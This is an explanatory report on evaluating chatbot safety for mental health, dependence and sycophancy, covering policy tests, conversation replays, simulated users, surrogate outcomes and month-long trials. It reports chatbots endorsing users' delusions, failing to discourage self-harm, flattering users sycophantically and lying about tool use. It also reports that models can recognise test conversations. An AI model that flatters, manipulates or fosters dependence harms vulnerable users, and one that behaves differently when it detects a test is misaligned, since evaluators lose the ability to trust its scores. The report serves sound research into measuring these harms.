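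In October, OpenAI added tests that check replies against its policies on emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model on these tests. Scores rose from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% for mental health, which covers delusions, psychosis and mania.

OpenAI built these tests from cases that its models had handled poorly, so the October scores don't show that the problem had nearly disappeared in ordinary use. A developer can train its model to handle the failures it has collected without fixing similar ones that it hasn't.

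OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes tests in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. A user might mention a grievance early on and much later ask a question that would look innocent without it. The report gives the gains from new training and from "safety summaries", which are short, temporary notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next. Within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

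The announcement omits the underlying rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. These tests also cover only acute dangers. A student who gradually stops making decisions without consulting a chatbot may never write anything that belongs in a safety summary.

Anthropic tests its Claude models on similar topics, including suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that its three newest models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single requests involving a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In June 2026 it found that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were worse in some respects than earlier models at discussing suicide and self-harm, and largely corrected the problem by changing the system prompt on its own website. The new prompt protects only people who use the models with that prompt. A company that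 builds a companion app on the same model writes its own system prompt, so the app may need separate tests.

### Replaying real conversations

Test questions written by researchers may differ from what people actually type. Developers can avoid this by replaying real conversations. They take a conversation between a user and an old model, delete the model's last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using this method to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

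The full study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. Where a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's standard tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right in 7 of the 13, about as many as expected by chance. The sample is small, but the standard tests did poorly for tests that inform launch decisions.

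Replays have problems too. For GPT-5.4, forecasts from replays were no better on average than assuming nothing would change, and one was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If 500 million people each sent ten messages a week, a behaviour at that threshold would occur 25,000 times a week.

Researchers outside the companies can test models on conversations that users donate. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They had newer models reply to each user message in the excerpts. They then used another model to check the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings for the user.

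Among excerpts chosen to test for delusional behaviour, the original chatbots showed it in 86% of replies and GPT-5.4 in 16%. About half of this drop comes from how the researchers selected the excerpts. They picked places where the chatbot had behaved badly, and because a model's replies are partly random, it won't behave equally badly every time. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, on the same excerpts, its rate was only 50%. The fall from 50% to 16% is a fairer estimate of the progress, and it is still substantial. Other models did less well than GPT-5.4, with a rate of 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

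Moore and colleagues also tested whether a longer history makes a model less safe. When they put 350 earlier messages in front of the excerpts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is more direct evidence than a comparison of early and late replies, because the user's latest messages stay the same while the history changes. The comparison may be uneven, since only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add. The automated judge matched human judgements only 78% of the time, so the rates are approximate.

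Every replay is limited because the user's side of the conversation is fixed. Moore and colleagues scored each new reply and then discarded it, and the next message in the excerpt was one the user had written to the old chatbot. A replay therefore can't show whether a better reply would have calmed the user or led them to close the app.

### Simulated users

Researchers can have a second model play the user, so that the user's messages respond to what the chatbot says. They first write a persona with a history, a state of mind and something the person wants. The chatbot under test receives only the messages. The second model writes an opening message in character, then responds to the chatbot's replies for a fixed number of turns. Researchers can also start further sessions that carry over whatever the chatbot would retain. A grader, usually a third model, then scores every reply and the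 whole conversation, so that researchers can see whether the chatbot's behaviour gets worse over time.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, built a test of this kind called SIM-VAIL. They combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six aims, such as seeking permission to do something risky. Each of the 30 personas had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations with a median length of eight turns. The grader scored each turn on 13 kinds of risk.

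Simulated conversations can detect harm from replies that seem kind. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask a chatbot whether a door handle is contaminated. If the chatbot says the handle is clean, the person feels better for a while, which makes them more likely to ask again, and this cycle keeps the disorder going. A grader who saw only one exchange might well approve of the reassurance.

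Concerning behaviour was most common with the personas for psychosis and mania and least common with those for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. Some behaviours traded off against each other, so reducing one risk could increase another.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that risk rose as conversations went on. The study's design may explain part of this increase. The simulated users were set up to provoke bad replies, so later messages may have been harder to handle. The software could also end a conversation once it classified the chatbot as having failed. Those conversations therefore end on a bad reply, which can make risk appear to build up even if every reply is equally likely to be bad. The results from DelusionEval, where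 the researchers changed only the conversation history, make a real increase more plausible.

OpenAI now tests its models with simulated users because the models were scoring close to the maximum on some earlier tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives results for conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies. The table shows the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies.

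| Topic | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.5% | 82.0% | 99.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.5% | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 86.8% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on all three topics, and GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score did not return to the earlier level. On OpenAI's test of fixed self-harm prompts, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 (94.5% vs. 91.7%). The differences between these two models are small and could be noise, but a developer that ran only the fixed test would conclude that the newer model was safer.

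The percentage of replies that break a policy also doesn't show how those replies are distributed across conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the self-harm policy in 14.4% of its replies. If every conversation had ten replies, those failures could all fall in about 14% of conversations, or every simulated user could have received at least one. Nor can the percentage distinguish a model that gives one poor reply and then recovers from a model that gets steadily worse, which is more worrying.

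### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

The most direct way to check a simulation is to compare it with people doing the same thing. Researchers have mostly done this for practical tasks. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compares simulated users with 107 people who used chatbots for maths tutoring and document writing, and reports that the simulated users were often too wordy and too polite. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in customer service, where simulated customers volunteered the relevant information at the start, tolerated mistakes and never became truly frustrated. AI agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

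The same faults could make a mental health test too easy. A chatbot can more easily respond well to a simulated patient who says plainly that she feels hopeless and has stopped going to work than to a real person, who might mention only that she is tired. But a simulated user may also stay in a conversation that a real person would leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) argues that researchers set the user's willingness to continue in advance, so such tests can't measure it. In a test of delusions, users who stay too long would exaggerate the risk, because real people get bored, go to bed or talk to a friend. The first error understates risk and the second overstates it, but researchers can't assume that they cancel out.

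Studies of mental health usually make narrower checks of their simulated users. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two researchers with doctoral training in clinical psychology read simulated messages in isolation and rated whether each expressed the intended level of distress and contained delusions. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built simulated users from real people's Reddit posts, ran conversations of 34 turns and checked that the simulated users' writing style matched the posts. These checks are worthwhile, but a simulated user can write like a particular person and still react to a chatbot quite differently from that person.

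According to the University of Oxford, SIM-VAIL's automated scores agreed substantially with those of clinicians who assessed the same conversations. This supports the scores for the chatbots' replies, but it is not evidence that real patients would have behaved as the personas did, because the conversations were simulated.

Transcripts of real conversations offer a harder test of simulated users. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses conversations in which people developed delusions, often that the chatbot was sentient. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the conversations much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. A realistic simulated user should therefore become more deluded when the chatbot agrees and less so when it objects, at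 roughly the rates found in real people. Researchers could test simulated users for this pattern. A persona with a fixed level of delusion would fail because it can't respond to the chatbot in this way.

Errors also accumulate in long simulations. If each message from a simulated user has a 2% chance of being one that no real person in that situation would write, a ten-turn conversation has an 82% chance of containing no such message. For 300 turns, or about ten a day for a month, the chance is 0.2%. Once the chatbot responds to an implausible message, the conversation can drift further and further from what would happen in real life. Mitchell and colleagues name this drift as a main limitation of the method, and note that most simulations still cover only a few sessions.

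A simulated month also lacks nearly everything that happens to a person in a month. A real user sleeps, argues with colleagues, gets a new job or meets someone. These events affect how much the person relies on a chatbot, and the chatbot may affect the events. A researcher can write some of them into the persona, but then the researcher decides what happens in the person's life.

Personas can also be stereotypes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a model told to play someone of a certain age, sex or background may draw on biases in its training data. A chatbot could then pass a test with simulated lonely old men and still harm real ones. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) adds that two people from the same group can react quite differently to the same reply, and that tests without memory miss harms that develop as a system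 adapts to one user. Cha argues these points rather than measuring them, but tests that start every conversation from nothing do have this gap.

Simulations are least useful for discovering effects that nobody has described, because the model playing the user can only act out patterns from its training data or instructions. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human-AI interaction at MIT, and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 scenarios based on 18 publicly reported cases in which chatbots had worsened people's symptoms. In an article on the MIT Media Lab's website, he describes this as a first step while better data and good studies of people are lacking. The scenarios can show whether chatbots would repeat known failures. But if regular chatbot use slowly changed how teenagers make friends and no one had noticed yet, the simulated teenagers would not show that change.

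The chatbot may also recognise that it is in a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as tests, the model labelled about 5% of real conversations, about 5% of replayed ones and almost 100% of conventional tests, including coding benchmarks, as tests. If chatbots can also recognise simulated patients, they may treat them more carefully than real ones.

### Hazard and harm

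All these tests measure a hazard, which is something about the model that could hurt people. To estimate the harm, a developer also needs to know how many people will encounter the behaviour and what it will do to them. If $N$ people use a chatbot, a share $e$ of them encounter a behaviour, and the behaviour raises their risk of some outcome by $\Delta$, the number of extra cases is

$$N \times e \times \Delta.$$

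A new model can score better than its predecessor on a test that counts bad replies and still cause more harm. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, 2% of them encounter replies that encourage dependence, and these replies raise their risk of becoming dependent by 1 percentage point. That makes 100,000 extra cases. The developer then releases a new model that gives such replies to only 1% of users, but it is also warmer and more persuasive, so the replies raise the risk by 3 points. The number of extra cases increases to 150,000.

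Tests with difficult prompts or simulated users do not estimate $e$. In simulated conversations about mental health, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies fell from 18% for GPT-5.5 to 0.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 95%. When OpenAI replayed ordinary conversations, it forecast that the share of disallowed mental health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The two methods differ in more than their prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but using the simulated results as a guide to everyday use would greatly overstate both the problem and the progress. The University of Oxford likewise warns that SIM-VAIL was not meant to show how often concerning conversations happen in ordinary use.

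Replays come closer to estimating $e$, at least for behaviours that a grader can recognise in one reply. But they count replies rather than people, so they can't show whether a thousand bad replies went to a thousand users or to ten. OpenAI tried replaying several turns instead of one and found no meaningful improvement in its forecasts. This result is reassuring for behaviours such as lying about tools, but it provides little evidence about dependence, which a grader may not be able to see in any reply.

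No test of outputs can measure $\Delta$, because it is a fact about people. Experiments on how sycophancy affects people are one way to estimate $\Delta$. A developer should fix some hazards without waiting for such experiments, such as a model encouraging suicidal users to harm themselves. Warmth, reassurance and agreement are harder to judge, because they help some users and may harm others. Eliminating them could make a chatbot worse for most people, but a test of outputs would score the change as an improvement.

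## Brief experiments and early outcomes used in place of late ones

To learn how a chatbot's replies affect people, a developer has to study people, and many of the harms take months or years to appear. A trial can be shorter if it measures a surrogate outcome, which is something that changes sooner than the harm itself. If a chatbot will eventually make its users depressed by keeping them awake, for example, a four-week trial could measure their sleep. Such a trial usually needs fewer participants too, because the chatbot's effect on the surrogate is larger than its effect on the later harm.

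### When an early outcome can stand in for a late one

Suppose a chatbot changes an early outcome by $a$, and each unit of that change alters the late outcome by $b$. The chatbot may also affect the late outcome by some other route, by an amount $c$. Its total effect is

$$ab + c,$$

but the early outcome can reveal only $ab$. It is a valid substitute if $c$ is zero, which means that it carries the whole effect. The statistician Ross Prentice turned this condition into a formal criterion in 1989. Among people with the same early outcome, those who had the product and those who didn't should do equally well later on. In the sleep example, users who slept badly should be no more depressed than non-users who slept just as badly.

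Suppose, as in the earlier example of a chain of effects, that a chatbot makes people lose sleep, which lowers their mood by 0.04 standard deviations (SD). If the chatbot also keeps them away from their friends, which lowers mood by another 0.06 SD, a trial that measures only sleep will miss more than half the harm. If the chatbot instead comforts them, which raises mood by 0.06 SD, it slightly improves mood overall even though the sleep result suggests harm. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

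The link between the early and late outcomes also has to be causal. If a shared cause such as stress doubled the apparent effect of sleep on mood, a researcher using sleep to predict harm to mood would predict twice the true harm. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns of the same overestimate when online platforms use short-term engagement to predict long-term retention.

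Averages can mislead even when an AI system affects mood only through sleep. For example, 90 out of 100 users might sleep 20 minutes longer, with no change in mood because they already slept well, while the other 10 sleep 90 minutes less and become depressed. Average sleep would then rise by 9 minutes, but average mood would fall.

### The heart drugs that worked and killed people

After a heart attack, people with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, reasonably believing that this would save lives. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes CAST, the study that tested this belief.

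The investigators first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the irregular beats. They then randomly assigned patients for whom it had worked to continue with a drug or take a placebo. Of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide, 63 died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The early outcome had improved in all of these patients before the comparison began, so researchers who measured only heartbeats would have judged the drugs a success.

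Irregular beats may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would do little to repair it. The drugs probably also provoked fatal rhythms in some patients, though the investigators could not establish the mechanism. A later phase of the trial tested another drug, moricizine, and also ended early after excess deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

Milder problems did not reveal the danger in CAST either. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about as common on the drugs as on the placebo. Similarly, a chatbot might cause psychiatric emergencies without first making many people slightly unhappy.

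People can also generalize too far from a surrogate's failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the CAST results to many heart conditions that the trial didn't cover. A surrogate may fail in one group of people and work in another.

### The surrogate index

A single early outcome is unlikely to capture all of a late effect, but several together might come close. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe how to combine them using two datasets. One comes from a new experiment and shows who received the product and everyone's early outcomes, but not their late ones. The other is older and includes both early and late outcomes, but doesn't need to involve the product.

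Suppose a developer wants to predict a chatbot's effect on depression after a year. In the older data, researchers fit an equation that predicts a person's depression from loneliness, sleep and time with friends measured 11 months earlier. With invented numbers, and every outcome in SDs, it might be

$$\text{depression} = 0.30 \times \text{loneliness} - 0.15 \times \text{sleep} - 0.10 \times \text{time with friends}.$$

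They then run a four-week trial of the chatbot, use the equation to predict each participant's depression a year after the start, and compare the average predictions for the two groups. If the chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.10 SD, sleep by 0.20 SD and time with friends by 0.30 SD, the predicted effect is

$$0.30(-0.10) - 0.15(-0.20) - 0.10(-0.30) = +0.03 \text{ SD}.$$

The chatbot would have seemed helpful if the researchers had looked only at loneliness, but the index predicts slightly more depression. The index weights each early outcome using the older data rather than the researchers' opinions.

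The prediction is correct if three assumptions hold. First, nothing confounds the comparison between the groups in the trial, which random assignment ensures. Second, the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early outcomes. Third, the relation between early and late outcomes is the same in the trial as in the older data, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The second assumption can't be tested with these two datasets, because neither records both the treatment and the late outcome for the same person.

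Athey and colleagues tested the method on a programme in California that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial in Riverside County had followed people for nine years and found that the programme raised their average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to predict that result from the early months in Riverside, using 13,725 people in three other counties as the older data. The table compares their predictions with those of a simpler method, which assumes that the effect so far will continue.

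| Early data used | Effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With 18 months of data, the index came very close to the actual nine-year average effect, while the simpler method was off by almost a factor of two because the programme's benefits faded. The test was slightly easier than it looks, since the nine-year average includes the 18 months the researchers had already observed. But for the remaining seven and a half years, the figures still imply a prediction of about 5.0 points against an actual effect of 5.3.

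The three-month result is more worrying because the index's prediction of 1.1 points was badly wrong despite a narrow 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.7. The interval accounts for chance but not for the possibility that an assumption is false. Only the nine-year result shows that 18 months was long enough and three months wasn't, and a developer using the method on a new product wouldn't have that result. The comparability assumption also failed a statistical check at 18 months, though the discrepancy was small. Without the assumption that the whole effect occurs through the early outcomes, the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

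Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the method more broadly, on nine long trials in poor countries. The index underestimated beneficial long-term effects by an average of 0.05 SD, probably in part because the researchers had not measured every early outcome that mattered. An error of that size is tolerable for a programme with large benefits, but it could be as large as the entire harm from a chatbot.

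### What online platforms have learned

Technology companies run many experiments and also need to judge long-term effects from early data. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with the effects measured after 63 days in 200 A/B tests at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but the predictions identified only 65% of the changes that proved beneficial after 63 days. Overall agreement can be high despite these misses because most changes to a product have little effect.

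*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought long-term effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-term ones. This is encouraging, but the exceptions tend to involve content quality. When YouTube made "trashy" and tabloid-style videos less prominent, people watched 0.5% less than the comparison group after three weeks, but more after three months. A developer that makes a chatbot less flattering could easily see the same early dip in use and abandon the change.

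Most of this experience concerns business outcomes, such as how many people return each day. It therefore supports using early engagement to predict later engagement, but a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot will score well on both.

### Sycophancy and the conversation people liked

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured early harm and early liking in the same people. In two of its three experiments, a total of 1,605 participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, such as a dispute over household chores. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight exchanges with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

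Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. Sycophantic replies lowered this willingness to repair the conflict by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and by 10% in the real ones. The replies also made people more certain that they had been right. Yet people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher and said they were more likely to come back for advice. A/B tests often collect only ratings, and a developer relying on such a test would have chosen the version that made people less willing to repair the conflict.

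The comparison exaggerates what an ordinary developer could achieve by removing sycophancy. For their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The 10% is therefore the difference between the effects of approval and condemnation, and some of it may come from the condemnation. They had no neutral chatbot because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. It's also unclear how many participants in the live experiment owed anyone an apology, since the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts. Nobody checked whether participants who felt less willing to apologise later lost friends.

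Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot for comparison, which they created by having a second model strip affirming language from the replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason to expect a smaller effect when the comparison is with a neutral chatbot.

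In another of their experiments, with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough (by 0.26 SD). They also expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it (0.18 SD). In a three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with the time they spent with others (0.20 SD). It made no detectable difference to the amount of time, although a researcher might reasonably have predicted a fall from the brief experiment. The brief experiment was therefore a better guide to how people would feel about their relationships than to what they would do. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues have also compared single with repeated exposure to a chatbot, and such comparisons are the only way to find out which brief results last.

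### Practice scores and exam scores

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI help with mathematics on nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems and then took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their notes and textbooks, with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away answers.

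| Help during practice | Practice score compared with notes only | Exam score compared with notes only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | About the same |

In most classrooms, students who do well in practice also do well in exams. A surrogate index fitted to old school records would therefore have predicted that both chatbots would raise exam scores, but neither did. The ordinary chatbot let students get problems right without doing the work that normally teaches them. Good practice scores had been a sign of learning only because students had to learn to get them. Any early outcome that an AI product can improve directly, such as the quality of a student's essays or a programmer's code, could mislead in the same way.

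Testing the students without the chatbot revealed the harm to their learning within a single lesson. Asking them wouldn't have revealed it, because those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. The exam result is still an early outcome, though. A student who does worse on the exam might catch up before the end of the year, or might fall further behind as later topics build on the ones they missed.

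### Stories that are better one at a time

An early test can also miss a harm because it examines people separately. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories, randomly assigning them to write alone, with one story idea from GPT-4, or with up to five. Another 600 people judged the stories. Compared with stories by people who wrote alone, they rated those by writers with access to five ideas about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, which included suitability for publication. The less creative writers benefited most.

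Doshi and Hauser then converted each story into a list of numbers representing its content and measured how similar the lists were. Stories written with AI ideas were more alike than those written without them. A judge reading a single story could not have noticed this, and using the AI did not leave any writer worse off.

Both findings can be true at once. If 100 writers each pick a premise at random from 1,000 possibilities, they will use about 95 different ones. If they instead all choose from the same 20 premises offered by an AI system, each better than what most of them would have thought of, every story may improve, but the collection will contain at most 20 premises. A developer can detect this loss of variety with little effort by comparing outputs with each other as well as grading each one.

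The experiment probably overstates the effect on what people read, because its writers could not steer the AI with their own prompts, as many real writers would. Whether similarity is harmful depends on what the ideas are for. Readers may not mind more similar stories, but a company looking for new products or a scientific field looking for new hypotheses would lose something if everyone's ideas became more alike.

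### Which early outcomes deserve trust

Researchers can trust an early outcome when trials long enough to observe the late outcome have shown that the early one predicts it. They have not yet shown this with AI products for harms such as depression or the loss of friends. Performance without the AI is the best early outcome available, because it measures the skill itself and so requires fewer assumptions than a proxy. Similarity between outputs has the same advantage. User ratings have the worst record, because people gave higher ratings to the sycophantic replies that made them less willing to apologise.

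Sleep, time with friends, willingness to apologise and feeling that one has talked enough are at most plausible early outcomes. Each has a believable connection to later welfare, but a chatbot could affect welfare in ways that don't involve any of them.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments, though even a few are very useful. The experiments also need to resemble the change the developer wants to evaluate. A platform might find that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, and then start sending everyone a notification on day seven. Activity on day seven would rise but no longer predict activity on day 60. Likewise, a surrogate that works for changes to a chatbot's memory might fail for changes to its tone.

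Even a large collection of long trials can produce a false link between early and late effects. If chance puts slightly lonelier people in the chatbot group, that group will look worse both after a month and after a year. Across many trials, early and late differences will then be correlated even if none of the chatbots had any effect. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each trial's participants in half, then estimating the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other.

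A bias towards harmless changes is harder to fix. Platforms usually stop an experiment that is clearly going badly, so most of their long experiments test changes that did no obvious damage. Surrogates that perform well in those experiments may have had little testing on harmful changes, which matter most for safety. AI developers will face the same difficulty, since they can't ethically keep people on a chatbot that seems to be hurting them.

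Until better evidence exists, developers should treat good and bad early results differently. A noticeable loss of sleep among users after four weeks is a good reason to extend the trial or delay the release, even though it may turn out not to matter. If users sleep as well as before, developers have ruled out one way the system could cause depression but still know little about the others.

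## Randomized trials of chatbot use lasting weeks

A brief experiment can suggest that a chatbot will harm people, but only a longer one can show whether the effect lasts. Since 2025, several research groups have paid people to talk to a chatbot regularly, or to give up AI, for two to four weeks. A developer could run a trial this long before a release, so it matters which harms such trials can detect.

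### Heavy use and loneliness

MIT and OpenAI ran one of the first large trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The 981 people who completed the trial answered weekly questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

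People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. The association with loneliness was slight. People whose daily time with ChatGPT was one standard deviation (SD) above average scored 0.03 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.04 SD. For emotional dependence, the difference was 0.10 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 0.14 SD.

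Participants chose how long to talk, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused any of these problems. Adjusting for loneliness at the start accounts for people who were already lonely, but not for someone who broke up with a partner in the second week and then turned to the chatbot.

People randomly assigned to the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned to text, but they didn't end up lonelier. This is a rough check on whether more use causes loneliness, but about two extra minutes a day may be too little to make a measurable difference.

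The original March 2025 version of the paper also reports that people who used a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time. Comparing people with equal usage partly undoes the random assignment, because being assigned a voice chatbot made people talk for longer. People who typed for six minutes a day were keener to use the chatbot than most text users, but six minutes was typical for voice users. The abstract of the October 2025 revision no longer mentions these effects.

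Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without it. Loneliness and contact with other people fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, talks about itself, claims to have feelings and shows interest in the user, while a relationship-avoiding one is cold and formal.

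They set the dose of this behaviour with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. If $h$ is the list at a certain layer of the model, and $v$ is a fixed list of the same length, the researchers replace $h$ with

$$h + \lambda v.$$

The researchers found $v$ using about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They adjusted $v$ until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the effect. The model, Meta's Llama 3.1, behaves as usual when $\lambda$ is 0, is very warm at +1 and is very cold at −1.

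Researchers could instruct a model to be friendly, but users can undo such an instruction by asking for a different tone. When simulated users did so, instructed models' scores moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, compared with less than 0.25 points for steered models. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with the dose, and the replies remained coherent.

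The vector also raised the model's sycophancy score in automated tests, from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but its results may still reflect sycophancy as well as warmth.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of five doses between −1 and +1. Separately, they randomly assigned half to discuss emotional and personal topics and half to debate government policy, and gave half a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. This factorial design lets researchers use the same participants to answer several questions with little loss of precision.

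### Liking the chatbot less and missing it more

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen slightly and ratings of the others had risen. A developer who tested only first conversations would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold.

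Each Friday, the researchers measured separation distress by asking people how sad they were that their conversations were finished for the week. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Averaged over the month, it was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions than with relationship-avoiding ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when the conversations were about to end for good, so people may have been reporting sadness about that instead. The difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions is more convincing, because both groups were about to lose their chatbot.

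Kirk and colleagues also counted the people who came to miss the chatbot more while liking it less, which they consider a possible sign of dependence. About 23% of participants fitted this pattern. Relationship-seeking versions raised the share by roughly 4 percentage points, or one extra person for every 23 exposed. Warm versions discussing emotions led to one extra person with this pattern for every 11 exposed, compared with cold versions discussing politics.

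Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm, but "harm" is a strong word here. A person fitted the pattern if their liking fell and their sadness rose, however slightly, and neither change shows that their life got worse. The evidence for the figure of 23 is also fairly weak. The test checked for an effect in only one direction and gave p = 0.025, so a conventional two-sided test would have given about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

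The trial found no sign that a chatbot's warmth affected people's health. The difference in emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and well-being, was 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). By Lehr's formula, a comparison with about 800 people on each side can reliably detect a difference of 0.14 SD. Adjusting for people's health before the trial roughly halved that, to 0.07 SD. The interval just excludes a harm as large as the 0.06 SD improvement people reported after leaving Facebook. But it covers only the difference between warm and cold chatbots, so it doesn't rule out an effect that both had equally.

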